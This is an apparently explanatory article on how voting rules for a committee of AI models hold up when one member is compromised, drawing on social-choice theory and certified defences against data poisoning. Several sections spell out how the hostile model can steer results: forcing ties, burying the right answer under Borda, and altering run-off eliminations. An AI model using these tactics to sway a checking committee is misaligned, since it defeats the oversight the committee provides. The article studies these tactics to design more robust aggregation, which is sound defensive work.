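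The plurality result comes from a standoff between voters who share a favourite but don't vote for it. Suppose four voters all like D best. Two of them like A next and B least, and the other two like B next and A least. If the first pair votes for A and the second pair for B, the draw picks A or B. If one voter switched to D alone, that voter's least favourite option would win, so nobody switches and D loses. If a fixed order breaks ties instead, the honest winner can't lose in this model when more than two-thirds of the voters like it best.

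These results don't show that a committee of models should prefer a fixed order. The standoff needs several voters who hide their real favourite, but in the committee only one member is hostile and the rest vote honestly. In a three-way tie, a random draw gives C a one-in-three chance of winning, while under a fixed order C wins either every such tie or none. A tiebreak that works well with one voting rule may work badly with another, which is the more useful lesson for a developer.

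### The chair's paradox

A committee could also give one member a casting vote. *Where Power Resides in Committees* (Granic and Wagner, 2018) lists the constitutional courts of France, Italy and Spain and the International Court of Justice among the bodies where the chair's ordinary vote also breaks ties. In 1969 the game theorist Robin Farquharson showed that this rule can lead to the outcome the chair likes least, even though it seems to give the chair more power.

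In his example, three members choose between three options by plurality, and everyone knows everyone's preferences:

- The chair prefers A, then B, then C.
- Member 2 prefers C, then A, then B.
- Member 3 prefers B, then C, then A.

The chair's vote matters only if the other two members disagree, and then whatever it votes for wins, so the chair can't do better than vote for A. Member 2 can predict this. A vote for C either elects C, member 2's favourite, or leaves A to win, while a vote for B could only help its least favourite option, so member 2 votes for C. Member 3 can then infer that B can't win, and it prefers C to A, so it votes for C as well. C, the chair's least favourite option, wins by two votes to one.

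The argument that the chair is weak depends on the other members voting strategically, so it doesn't apply to a compromised chair on a committee of honest members. If all three vote for their favourites, the votes are A, C and B, and the chair's casting vote elects A, the chair's favourite. Honest members vote this way because they report their best judgement. They also don't know that the chair is compromised or what the adversary wants.

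Even among strategic voters, the paradox doesn't always hold. *The Trembling Chairman Paradox* (Alós-Ferrer, 2022) allows for occasional mistakes and finds two stable outcomes, one in which the chair gets its worst option and one in which it gets its best. The paradox is the only outcome left under a stricter test, which assumes that serious mistakes are much rarer than minor ones. *The Bayesian chair voting game* (Granic) studies members who don't know the chair's preferences. Its model also has outcomes in which the chair gets its favourite option, and the results of a laboratory experiment closely matched the model's predictions.

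People don't reliably punish the chair even when they know its preferences. Granic and Wagner paid participants according to which option won, using the preferences listed above. The chair's favourite won in 56% of votes in a first experiment with 96 people and 48% in a second with 120, although in theory it should never have won. In the first experiment, only 21% of the chair's wins came from the casting vote. In most of its other wins, member 2 had voted for A, although voting for C would have earned it about four euros more on average.

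### A compromised chair

A casting vote gives the chair one vote plus the power to settle any tie that this vote creates. In a committee of three, a compromised chair can elect any option whenever the two honest members disagree. In a committee of five whose honest members vote A, A, B and C, a compromised chair can elect A, B or C.

On yes-or-no questions, a casting vote adds power only in committees with an even number of members, since odd-numbered ones don't tie. The 27.1% error rate is for a committee of four in which the compromised chair decides every tie.

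*DACE For Railway Acronym Disambiguation* (2025) describes a system that works out what acronyms in railway documents stand for and keeps the tiebreaker out of the main vote. If an even number of models split equally, for example two to two, the system asks another model and recounts with its vote included. With four models and two possible answers, this gives the same results as a majority of five, so a compromised model can do the same damage whether it is the tiebreaker or one of the four. With more than two options, a compromised tiebreaker can't break a two-two split in favor of a third answer, because that answer would have only one vote.

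The same system's second safeguard is riskier. If the models' answers scatter widely, the system discards the vote and uses the answer of the model with the best record. If that model is compromised, the system returns whatever answer it gives, even if no honest model agrees. Choosing the fallback model by accuracy doesn't prevent this, because a compromised model that votes wrong only on even splits can still have the best record.

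## Do second votes settle ties safely?

Second votes can settle a tie with information that a random draw or a fixed order ignores. But in a close vote, the compromised member can use its first vote to create a tie, so that everyone's second votes are counted. Whether this helps the compromised member depends on the counting rule and the honest members' second choices.

### Ways to count a ranked ballot

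Let A > B > C stand for a ballot that puts A first, B second and C last. A developer can count such ballots in several ways:

- Second votes among tied options: the program counts first votes, and if options tie for the lead, the tied option with the most second votes wins.
- Bucklin: if no option has a majority of first votes, the program adds everyone's second votes to the first votes, and the option with the highest total wins. With more options it can go on to third votes.
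- Top-two run-off: the two options with the most first votes go to a second round, where each ballot counts for whichever of the two it ranks higher.
- Instant run-off: the program removes the option with the fewest first votes, passes those ballots to their next choices, and repeats this until an option has a majority.
- Borda: each ballot gives points by rank, again two, one and none with three options.

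Under every rule here except Borda, an option with a majority of first votes always wins. Borda counts lower choices on every question, even when most members agree.

Language models can fill in ranked ballots. Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, prompted models to rank the possible answers by likelihood and collected eight responses to each question. Their opening example shows why lower choices might matter. The first choices in four responses are A, A, B and C, so A has a plurality. But two of the responses rank A last, and all four rank B first or second.

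The researchers compared a plain vote with instant run-off, Borda and a "reciprocal rank" score, which gives one point for first place, a half for second and a third for third. Over six tests, ranked voting raised the average accuracy of the small model LLaMA-3.2-3B by 2.2 to 3.3 percentage points and that of Qwen-2.5-3B by 4.6 to 5.0. Qwen gained most on questions about dates, where instant run-off raised its accuracy from 48.0% to 60.7%. On the same test, Borda slightly lowered LLaMA's accuracy. These gains suggest that a model's lower choices contain useful information, at least when no adversary has written any of them.

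### Two committees of three

In a committee of three that settles ties by second votes, the honest ballots might be A > B > C and B > A > C. The compromised member can then elect A or B by voting for it, or force a three-way tie by putting C first, just as under plain plurality. In that tie, the honest members' second votes split evenly between A and B, so the compromised member's second vote decides which of the two wins. C can't win because it has no second votes.

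Now suppose the honest ballots are A > C > B and B > C > A. If the compromised member again puts C first, all three options tie on first votes, and C is certain to win on second votes because both honest members put it second.

The next table shows the best chance of winning that the compromised member can give C under each rule. For comparison, a random draw gives C a one-in-three chance in both committees.

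| Rule | A > B > C and B > A > C | A > C > B and B > C > A |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, ties drawn at random | 33% | 33% |
| Second votes among tied options | 0% | 100% |
| Bucklin | 0% | 100% |
| Borda | 0% | 100% |
| Either run-off, three-way tie removes C | 0% | 0% |
| Either run-off, three-way tie removes A or B | 0% | 100% |

The run-offs still need a tiebreak because three options tie for last place with one vote each. If a random draw removes one of them, C survives two times in three, and it then wins in the right-hand committee.

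How often the honest members leave this opening depends on how good their second choices are. Suppose A is the right answer, and one honest member chose A while the other chose B. The member that chose A has no reason to rank one wrong answer above the other, so it is equally likely to put B or C second. Let s be the chance that a member whose first choice is wrong puts the right answer second.

Both honest members then put C second with probability (1 − s)/2, and the compromised member can elect C for certain. Half of the time, exactly one of them puts C second. In that case the compromised member can make the second votes tie as well, and a final random draw gives C one chance in three. C's overall chance is therefore

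(1 − s)/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 − s/2.

C's chance is lower than the one third it would have in a random draw only if s is above two thirds. If wrong members order the remaining answers at random, s is one half and C's chance is about 42%, so second votes are worse than a random draw at keeping C out. If s is 90%, C's chance falls to about 22%.

### Is C a fair compromise?

When the honest ballots are A > C > B and B > C > A, there is a case for choosing C, because each honest member prefers it to the other's favourite. If the third member were also honest and liked C best, C would beat both A and B by two votes to one. For a question of taste, such as which of three drafts reads best, many people would accept C as the obvious compromise.

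The honest ballots alone don't favour C, though, because they split one to one on every pair of options and give each option two Borda points. C wins because an outsider added a vote for it, and A or B would have won if the outsider had voted for it instead. C also fails the requirement that the result be some honest member's choice, if "choice" means first choice.

When the question has a right answer, C is usually less likely to be right than A or B. Suppose there are three options, all equally likely to be right at the start, and each honest member is right 90% of the time. A can be right if only the member who chose B is wrong, but C can be right only if both honest members are wrong. The second votes are some evidence for C, because a member who is wrong may still have put the right answer second. If that happens with probability s, the ratio of A's chance of being right to C's is 9(1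 − s) to s².

If second choices are no better than random, C is right less than 3% of the time in this situation. Even if s is 90%, C is right only 31% of the time, slightly less often than A or B. C is the answer most likely to be right only when s is above about 91%. A developer who treats C as a compromise is therefore assuming that models that get a question wrong nearly always rank the right answer second.

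### When lower choices always count

In the committees of three, the honest members disagreed about their first choice, so the compromised member could already pick between A and B. Borda can also overturn a result on which most members agree. Suppose a committee of five casts these ballots:

- three honest members: A > B > C
- one honest member: B > C > A
- the compromised member: B > C > A

A gets two points from each of three ballots, for a total of six. B gets one point from each of those ballots and two from each of the other two, for a total of seven. B wins, although three of the five members put A first. Under any of the other rules, A would win at once, whatever the compromised member did.

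The compromised member's low ranking of A matters as much as its high ranking of B. Among the honest ballots, A leads B by three first votes to one, but by only six Borda points to five. If the compromised member had voted B > A > C, A and B would have tied at seven points. By ranking A last, below an option with no chance of winning, it moves the gap by two points instead of one, and B finishes ahead by seven points to six.

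In the running example, exactly three of the four honest members are right on 29.2% of questions, and majority rule gets all of these right. Suppose there are three options and the honest members rank their lower choices at random. With Borda, the compromised member can then make a wrong answer win outright on one in sixteen of these questions and tie for first place on another five in sixteen. If a coin flip settles those ties, Borda gets about 22% of these questions wrong, or 6.4% of all questions. These errors alone exceed the 5.2% error rate of majority rule on yes-or-no questions.

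A compromised member can do more damage when there are more options to rank. With six, a first place earns five points and a second place four. If all four honest members put A first and B second, A has 20 points and B has 16. The compromised member puts B first and A last, and B wins by 21 to 20. The result fails even the least demanding standard, that an option every honest member ranks first should win. With five options, the number of answers models rank in Wang and colleagues' open-ended prompts, the same attack produces a tie.

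Their reciprocal-rank score is safer because it gives first places much more weight. In the committee where Borda picked the wrong option, A would score 3.67 and B 3.5. When all four honest members put A first, A scores at least four and B at most three, so no single ballot can overturn a unanimous honest vote. But the score doesn't protect every honest majority. With five options, if both members who prefer B put A last, B wins by 3.5 to 3.4.

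### Changing which option drops out

Instant run-off can't overturn a majority of first votes, but it has a different weakness. Wang and colleagues illustrate the rule with eight ballots: three rank A > B > C, two rank B > C > A, and three rank C > A > B. B has the fewest first votes and drops out, its two ballots pass to C, and C wins five to three.

Suppose a compromised member changes its ballot from A > B > C to B > A > C. A now has two first votes, and B and C have three each. A drops out, its two remaining ballots pass to B, and B wins by five votes to three. The compromised member has changed the winner by changing which option drops out. In both cases the final lead of two votes looks comfortable, but one vote decided which option dropped out in the earlier round.

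### The case for a run-off

The best evidence in favour of a second count comes from image classifiers. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) studied data poisoning, in which an adversary adds, removes or alters examples in the training data. An existing defence, Deep Partition Aggregation, splits the training data into separate portions, trains one classifier on each and takes a vote. Each example lies in only one portion, so an adversary that alters one example can corrupt at most one classifier, and so one vote. This adversary can choose which classifier to target, whereas a committee's compromised member is fixed in advance.

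In a plain vote, models that choose neither of the two leading options don't affect which of the two wins. The run-off counts these models too, giving each one's vote to whichever finalist it scored higher. This requires no new training because each classifier already scores every option.

The paper's main example has seven models:

| Models | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
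| Two | cat | dog | deer |
| One | cat | fox | dog |
| One | dog | cat | horse |
| One | dog | cat | fox |
| One | horse | cat | dog |
| One | fox | cat | dog |

Rezaei and colleagues count three first-round votes for cat, two for dog, and one each for horse and fox. In the second round, cat beats dog by five votes to two because the models that chose horse and fox both prefer cat. If the adversary switched one model from cat to dog, dog would win a plain vote, but cat would still win the run-off by four votes to three.

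A second round also gives the adversary more ways to attack, and the paper identifies three:

1. Turn enough models from the winner to the runner-up to change the second round. In the example this takes two changed votes.
2. Push the winner out in the first round by lifting two other options above it. This also takes two, for example by switching one model from cat to horse and another from cat to fox.
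3. Lift a third option past the runner-up in the first round, then have it beat the winner in the second. Horse or fox would need three changed votes, because six of the seven models prefer cat to either of them.

The third attack is the least obvious, since the adversary takes votes away from the runner-up instead of the winner.

How many votes the second attack must change depends on the tiebreak. Rezaei and colleagues settle ties in favour of the option with the lower number, and the example works if cat has the lowest number. If cat had the highest number, the adversary could eliminate it by switching one model from cat to horse. Cat, dog and horse would then have two votes each, and dog and horse would advance to the second vote.

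### The run-off certificate

A certificate guarantees that the result stays the same unless the adversary makes at least a certain number of changes. For the run-off, it depends on the gap between two options, which is the votes for one minus the votes for the other, plus one if the tiebreak favours the first. Switching one model from the leader to a rival shrinks the gap by two, so the number of models the adversary must switch for the rival to overtake is at least half the gap, rounded up.

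For the first round, the calculation asks how many changes would put two rivals above the winner at once. A vote moved from the winner to one rival shrinks that rival's gap by two and the other rival's gap by one. If the gaps are i and j, and both are at least two, the number of changes needed is

d(i, j) = 1 + min{d(i − 1, j − 2), d(i − 2, j − 1)}.

If either gap is one or less, the answer is half the larger gap, rounded up. The program checks every pair of rivals and takes the smallest answer as the first-round bound.

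A challenger has to overtake the runner-up to qualify for the second round, and then beat the winner. The runner-up has already qualified, so it only has to beat the winner. For the other challengers, one changed vote may help with both steps, so the program counts the changes needed for each and takes the larger count, not the sum. The second-round bound is the smallest result across all challengers.

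The certificate is the smaller of the two bounds, because the adversary can attack whichever round is weaker. In the seven-model example, both bounds are two, so no single altered training example can change the result. A committee could use the same calculation on its own ballots, where a certificate of at least two would mean that no member decided the result alone.

### Gains and losses

Rezaei and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). They measured the share of test images that the models provably classify correctly no matter how the adversary alters up to a given number of training examples. The table shows how much the run-off adds to that share with everything else unchanged.

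| Test | Altered examples | Plain vote | Run-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1,200 models | 100 | 92.1% | 92.4% |
| Digits, 1,200 models | 500 | 32.4% | 37.2% |
| Photographs, 250 models | 10 | 44.3% | 46.1% |
| Photographs, 250 models | 40 | 19.0% | 23.2% |
| Traffic signs, 100 models | 5 | 46.2% | 46.1% |
| Traffic signs, 100 models | 20 | 22.8% | 26.9% |

The run-off helps most against strong attacks. Against the weakest attacks it helps only a little, and on traffic signs it sometimes did worse, by at most 0.25 percentage points. The researchers attribute these losses to the second round because it uses models that got the image wrong, and those models' preferences between the finalists are less reliable.

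The paper's abstract also reports improvements of 12 to 27 points over the previous best method, but most of that gain comes from averaging the scores of 16 or 32 classifiers trained on each portion of the data, rather than from the run-off. On photographs with 20 altered examples, the previous best method guaranteed 19.9% of images. Averaging with a plain vote raised this to 47.0%, and adding the run-off raised it to 47.6%.

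A better argument for the run-off is that it needs little computation. On a set of photographs divided into 250 portions, training took about three hours, compared with 47 hours for a rival method that used 16 times as many classifiers. The run-off gave slightly weaker guarantees than the rival against 10 altered examples and stronger ones against 40.

These experiments show that a second count can widen a lead enough to matter. But the size of the gain doesn't apply to a committee of five with one compromised member, because the experiments used 50 to 1,200 classifiers and even the mildest attack in the tables allowed five altered examples.

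### What later work did with the run-off

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, applied the run-off to classifiers that each see different input features, such as different pixels. An adversary that controls one pixel, in training and in use, can corrupt only one classifier. In their example with four models and three labels, the run-off guarantees that one corrupted feature cannot change the result, while a plain vote does not.

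In the paper's tests, the run-off raised the share of images with a guaranteed correct result by up to 12.3 percentage points on digits and 3.8 on photographs. The typical guarantee rose from 9 to 12 corrupted pixels on digits and from 11 to 13 on photographs.

They also found that the second round can improve accuracy without any attack. With 150 weak classifiers voting on digits, accuracy rose from 52.5% to 67.3%. Rezaei and colleagues reported small losses. The results probably differ because votes scatter more when each model sees only a few pixels, so the second round has more votes to recover. The run-off can't help on yes-or-no questions, because with only two labels it is identical to the plain vote.

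In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) count the method among the leading certified defences, but they keep the plain vote and don't adopt the second round. They get stronger guarantees by calculating how many false labels it takes to change each classifier's vote.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends the approach from labels to text by having the models vote on each successive word or part of a word. It too uses a plain vote, but adds a calculation of how many changes an adversary needs to make the committee produce one particular harmful word.

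*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) points out that the guarantees from methods that split the training data don't cover backdoors, where an adversary plants an error during training that a pattern in the question later triggers. When all members read the same question, changing it can affect every member at once, and a second round doesn't help if most of them make the same error.

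Voting theorists study the same problem using the margin of victory, the smallest number of ballots that would have to change to alter the result. *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* (2026) gives a bound for run-offs in which noise is added to the counts to protect voters' privacy. Suppose the noise moves each first-round count by at most η and the final margin by less than ζ. If the noisy run-off picks the wrong winner, the true margin of victory was at most 2 + max(2η, η + ζ/2) ballots, so a safe result again needs room for error in both rounds.

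### When the honest lead grows

A run-off protects a committee of five when the members who chose neither finalist prefer the right one. Suppose A is the right answer. Two honest members rank the options A > B > C, one ranks them B > A > C, and one ranks them C > A > B, while the compromised member votes B > C > A. A and B tie with two first choices each, and A wins the run-off 3–2 because the member who chose C prefers A to B.

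| Rule | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A 2, B 2, C 1 | Tie |
| Second votes among tied options | A 2, B 2 | Tie |
| Bucklin | A 4, B 4, C 2 | Tie |
| Borda | A 6, B 6, C 3 | Tie |
| Either run-off | A 3, B 2 | A wins |

Among the honest ballots, A leads B by two first votes to one, so one more vote for B would tie them. In the run-off, the member who chose C supports A, which extends A's lead among the honest members to three votes to one. Switching to C doesn't help the compromised member either, because the member who chose B prefers A to C.

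The other rules fail here because they count the second votes of A's own supporters. Both supporters put B second, which helps B catch up with A under Bucklin or Borda. In a run-off, their ballots count only for A.

When two honest members choose the right answer, A, and the other two choose different wrong answers, A is safe only if both of those other members rank it second. If each does so with probability s, the chance that both do is s². If either prefers the other's wrong answer to A, the compromised member can vote for that answer and force a run-off that A loses. In the running example with three options, assuming again that no two honest members give the same wrong answer on these questions, a run-off gives an error rate of about 0.4% + 4.9% × (1 − s²). That is 1.3% if s is 90% and 4.0% if s is 50%. A random draw gives 2.8%, so the run-off is better only if s is above about 71%.

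If two honest members share the same wrong answer, there are no votes for a third answer that the run-off could use to break the tie. For example, if two ballots rank A > B > C and two rank B > A > C, A and B tie at every stage, so the compromised member still decides.

A run-off can also endanger a result that was safe under plurality. In the earlier committee of seven, cat has three first votes, dog two, and horse and fox one each. If one of dog's votes comes from the compromised member, cat leads dog by three honest votes to one, so no single vote can stop cat from winning under plurality. But if the members who chose horse and fox prefer dog to cat, dog wins the run-off by four votes to three, and the compromised member's vote decides the result.

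## Can any voting rule take this power away?

No rule can take this power away if it treats all members alike, treats all options alike and always elects one sensible winner. Suppose a committee of five has four honest members, two who rank the options A > B > C and two who rank them B > A > C. Swapping A and B on all four ballots still leaves two of each kind, so the honest ballots give no reason to prefer A to B or B to A.

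Now suppose the compromised member votes A > B > C. All five members rank both A and B above C, so a sensible rule elects A or B. If the compromised member votes B > A > C instead, the five ballots are the same as before with A and B swapped. A rule that treats the options alike must then elect whichever of A and B it didn't elect before. The compromised member can therefore get either result under any such rule.

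This argument needs fewer assumptions than May's theorem, which covers only two options and assumes that a vote for an answer never hurts it. Dropping that assumption doesn't take away the compromised member's power. For example, a rule for yes-or-no questions could pick the answer with an odd number of votes. In a committee of five, exactly one answer has an odd number, so the rule never ties, and it treats all members equally and both answers equally. But changing any single vote changes the result, so the compromised member decides every question.

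If the choice between A and B doesn't come from the compromised ballot, it has to come from chance or from a bias in the rule. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) describes two common biases, a fixed order of the options and a fixed member whose ranking settles ties. A committee with an odd number of members has no ties on yes-or-no questions, so a bias that only breaks ties doesn't help there. It has to be strong enough to overrule a three-two majority. The only other way to remove the compromised member's power is to return a result that stays the same when A and B are swapped, such as C, both A and B, or no answer.

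*An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys, 2026) proves a general version that also covers chess tournaments and football leagues. If exchanging two tied players leaves the whole record unchanged, a rule can rank one above the other only by using something outside the record, such as a coin toss or alphabetical order. Feys gives the example of the 2010 Wimbledon match that ended 70–68 in the fifth set. Wimbledon later introduced a short playoff at 12–12 in the final set, which Feys thinks only moves the arbitrary choice elsewhere. A committee's playoff need not be arbitrary if it consists of asking another honest model.

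### Rules that never tie

In the smallest case, two members prefer different options. Swapping their ballots has the same effect as swapping the options, so no rule that treats both members alike and both options alike can pick a winner.

In 1983 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out when this problem arises in general. Suppose n members each rank all m options. A rule that treats members alike, treats options alike and never ties exists unless m is a sum of divisors of n that are greater than 1, with repeats allowed.

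| Members | Divisors above 1 | Numbers of options with no such rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3, 6, 9 and so on |
| 4 | 2, 4 | every even number |
| 5 | 5 | 5, 10, 15 and so on |
| 6 | 2, 3, 6 | every number from 2 upwards |

*The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) proves the condition by sorting the options into groups. Take a set of ballots and count the ways of renaming the options that leave the set unchanged, including renaming nothing. If there are g of them, the ballots split into batches of g, each made up of a ranking and its renamed versions, so g divides n. Two options belong to the same group if one of these renamings turns the first into the second. The size of each group divides g, and therefore n. A tie-free rule can elect only an option that is alone in its group. If every group has at least two options, the rule cannot elect any of them, and m is a sum of divisors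 of n greater than 1.

The condition permits some strange rules. With three members and four options, the ballots could be A > B > C > D, B > C > A > D and C > A > B > D. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves these ballots unchanged, so the rule must elect D, which every member ranks last. A developer would probably add the Pareto condition, which says that an option can't win if every member prefers some other option to it. Then no tie-free rule exists whenever m is at least as large as the smallest divisor of n above 1. That rules out three or more options for a committee of three, and five or more for a committee of five. (Feys quotes Moulin's result in this stricter form, which is correct only with the Pareto condition.)

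A committee of five with three options can therefore have a tie-free rule. Even if the first votes are A, A, B, B and C, the member who put C first must still rank A against B, and the rule can use that ranking to choose between them. But a tie-free rule doesn't protect the committee, because if it satisfies the Pareto condition, the compromised member can still choose between A and B when the honest ballots are mirror images.

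### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The best-known impossibility result about dishonest voting comes from Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975), who proved it independently. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, state it for rules that always return exactly one winner, choose from at least three options and accept every possible ranking from every voter. Any such rule has at least one of these properties:

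- It is dictatorial: the first choice of one fixed voter always wins.
- It is imposing: at least one option never wins, whatever the ballots.
- It is manipulable: on some set of ballots, a voter can get a result it prefers by misreporting its ranking.

A voter can manipulate plurality voting, for example. Suppose one voter votes for a, another votes for b, and a third ranks the options c > b > a. Ties go to the earliest letter. If the third voter honestly votes for c, all three options tie and a wins, which is that voter's least favourite. If the third voter votes for b instead, b wins, which that voter prefers to a.

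To see why the theorem holds, suppose that a rule is strategyproof and that every option can win. Say that a group of voters controls the result if, whenever all of them rank one option above another, the lower one can't win. All the voters together control the result, because a strategyproof rule under which every option can win also satisfies the Pareto condition. Now split a controlling group into two parts, Y and Z, and consider these ballots, with any further options at the bottom:

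| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Y | a > b > c |
| Z | c > a > b |
| Everyone else | b > c > a |

Option b can't win, because Y and Z together control the result and all their members rank a above b. If a wins, it wins even though only Y prefers it to c. If c wins, it wins even though only Z prefers it to b. Under a strategyproof rule, a group that gets its way once against everyone else, on one pair of options, must get its way on every pair and every set of ballots. Otherwise some voter could gain by changing its ballot. So either Y or Z controls the result alone. Repeatedly splitting the controlling group leaves a single voter, who is a dictator.

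The theorem is about voters who misreport because they gain from it. It doesn't explain the compromised member's power on yes-or-no questions, since it applies only to three or more options, and majority rule is strategyproof with two. Nor would a strategyproof rule remove that power. According to *Anonymous, non-manipulable, binary social choice* (2020), if every voter prefers one of the two options, the only strategyproof rules that treat voters alike are those with a fixed threshold: "yes" wins if it has at least k votes, and otherwise "no" wins. The compromised member is pivotal whenever exactly k − 1 honest members vote "yes". In the running example, this happens with the following frequencies:

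| Votes needed for "yes" | Right answer is "yes" | Right answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 29.2% | 0.4% |
| 5 of 5 | 65.6% | 0.01% |

Thresholds of one and two give the same figures with the columns swapped. Raising the threshold, like a fixed default of "no", lets the compromised member block a true "yes" much more often. Only thresholds of zero and six remove its power entirely, because under either one the committee gives the same answer to every question.

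With three or more options, a dictatorship is strategyproof, but it is a disaster if the dictator is the compromised member. Plurality is manipulable, yet it overrides the compromised member whenever three of the four honest members agree. Strategyproofness is therefore a poor guide to how much damage a compromised member can do. (When the options have a natural order, such as numbers, taking the median can be strategyproof without a dictator.)

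### Rules that return several answers

Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, object that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes ties are impossible, when they may only be rare. A reasonable rule might escape the theorem by allowing a few ties. The paper therefore studies rules that return a set of winners and leave the final choice to a later step, as when the US House of Representatives decided the 1824 presidential election.

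Voters may disagree about what will happen in that later step, so it is less obvious when a lie pays off. Duggan and Schwartz count a change from one set of winners to another as a gain in two cases. In the first, some option in the new set is better than everything in the old one, which would attract an optimist. In the second, some option in the old set is worse than everything in the new one, which would attract a pessimist. They prove that with three or more options, no rule meets all four of these conditions:

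- No voter can ever gain by misreporting.
- Every option is among the winners on some set of ballots.
- No voter's first choice is always the only winner.
- There is a single winner if all voters submit the same ranking, and still a single winner if one of them then swaps its top two options.

The fourth condition excludes voting rules that avoid manipulation by producing ties far too often. One such rule returns every option that at least one member ranks first. Neither an optimist nor a pessimist can gain by lying under this rule. But if all four honest members choose A and the compromised member chooses B, A and B tie. If the committee gives no answer when options tie, the compromised member can prevent an answer to every question, including the 65.6% on which all the honest members are right.

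Duggan and Schwartz also prove a version without the fourth condition. Suppose every option is the only winner on some set of ballots, and no member can gain by misreporting its preferences. Then there is some member whose first choice is always among the winners. If the rule treats members alike, this is true of every member, so the compromised member can always get its favourite among the winners.

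The original theorem applies again if a developer adds a step that picks one winner from the set, such as the first alphabetically. Conitzer and Walsh point out that the two steps together then form a single-winner rule.

### Drawing a ballot at random

Gibbard extended the theorem to random rules in 1977. A random rule is strategyproof if an honest ballot gives a voter the best expected result for any numerical values that match the voter's ranking of the options. Gibbard proved that every such rule amounts to choosing at random among simpler rules of two kinds: those in which at most one voter's ballot affects the result, and those in which at most two options can ever win.

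If a rule for choosing among three or more options must also satisfy the Pareto condition, only random dictatorship remains. The program picks one voter at random, with probabilities fixed in advance, and that voter's first choice wins. Brandt and Lederer (2024) note in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* that these rules have a large variance and fail to find good compromises.

In the running example, if every member has the same chance, the program draws an honest ballot four times in five, and that ballot is wrong 10% of the time. It draws the compromised ballot one time in five, and that ballot can always be wrong. The error rate is

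0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 100% = 28%.

Majority rule gets 5.2% of yes-or-no questions wrong. Drawing a ballot at random amounts to picking one of the five models at random and ignoring the rest. Its one advantage is that the compromised member never has more than a one-in-five chance of deciding the answer, but it has that chance on every question, even when all the honest members agree.

The other kind of rule is little better. A program could draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. With three options, the draw leaves out the right answer a third of the time.

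Brandt and Lederer get more attractive rules by weakening the definition. They count a lie as successful only if it improves the voter's expected result for every set of values that matches its ranking. This allows a lottery in which each option's chance is proportional to its vote count raised to some power. If the counts are squared, a three-two vote gives the leading option nine chances in thirteen. As the power rises, the lottery comes closer to plurality. The table shows how often each rule returns the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question in the running example, when the compromised member always votes wrong.

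| Honest members who are right | Random ballot | Squares | Fifth powers | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 5.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 3 | 40% | 30.8% | 11.6% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 69.2% | 88.4% | 100% |
| All questions | 28.0% | 16.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

The random rules do better than majority rule when the honest members split evenly, but worse on all the easier questions, which are far more common. Tossing a coin after every three-two vote has the same effect. The compromised member can no longer decide the result when the honest members split two to two, but when they split three to one, it can join the minority and force a coin toss on a result it could not have changed under majority rule. The error rate rises to 17.4%.

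### How small can one member's influence be?

Under any deterministic yes-or-no rule that respects unanimity, a single member can sometimes decide the result. Respecting unanimity means that the result is "yes" if everyone votes "yes" and "no" if everyone votes "no". Suppose all members start at "yes" and switch to "no" one at a time. The result has to change at some step, and the member that switches at that step is pivotal, meaning that its vote decides the result given the others' votes. A designer can only try to make such situations rare.

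The computer scientists Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial studied how rare deciding votes can be. They defined a member's influence as the probability that the member's vote decides the result when fair coin flips set all the other votes. For a single member, this is the same as the Penrose–Banzhaf index, but Ben-Or and Linial applied it to every possible yes-or-no rule, including rules that don't treat members alike. They concentrated on balanced rules, which return "yes" on exactly half of all possible sets of votes. Some such restriction is needed because a rule that always returns "yes" gives no member any influence.

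In a balanced rule, the members' influences add up to at least 100%, so at least one member of a committee of five must have an influence of 20% or more. A dictatorship has the smallest possible total, but one member has all of it. Under majority rule, each of the five members has an influence of 37.5%.

Ben-Or and Linial also found a rule, now called "tribes", that gives every member of a large committee much less influence than majority rule does. It divides the members into small groups, and the result is "yes" if at least one group votes "yes" unanimously. A member is pivotal only if everyone else in its group votes "yes" and no other group votes "yes" unanimously. With groups of a suitable size, each member's influence is roughly proportional to log n / n, where n is the number of members.

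*The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions*, by Kahn, Kalai and Linial, proved a conjecture of Ben-Or and Linial that in every balanced rule for n members, at least one member has an influence of at least a fixed constant times log n / n. That member may not be the compromised one, but if all members have the same influence, the bound applies to the compromised member too.

*More on the influence of variables on boolean functions*, lecture notes by Linial, Cherniavsky and Rudra (2005), gives a short version of the proof. The proof expresses the rule as a weighted sum of patterns, each of which depends only on whether a set of members cast an even or an odd number of "no" votes. If patterns with sets of at least (log n)/10 members carry a tenth or more of the total squared weight, the influences add up to at least a constant times log n, so the average influence is at least of order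 log n / n. Otherwise, patterns with smaller sets carry more than nine tenths of that weight, and an inequality shows that some member's influence is far greater than log n / n.

Under majority rule, each member's influence shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, much more slowly than log n / n. Majority rule is also easier for a coalition to sway than some other rules if the remaining votes are random. *Introduction to Boolean Analysis* (2025) explains that an adversary can bias a majority vote by bribing on the order of √n voters. Miklós Ajtai and Linial constructed a rule that requires bribing at least on the order of n/log² n. The theorem of Kahn and colleagues implies that about n/log n bribes are enough under any balanced rule. In a group of a million, ignoring constant factors, √n is 1,000, n/log² n is about 5,000 and n/log n is about 72,000.

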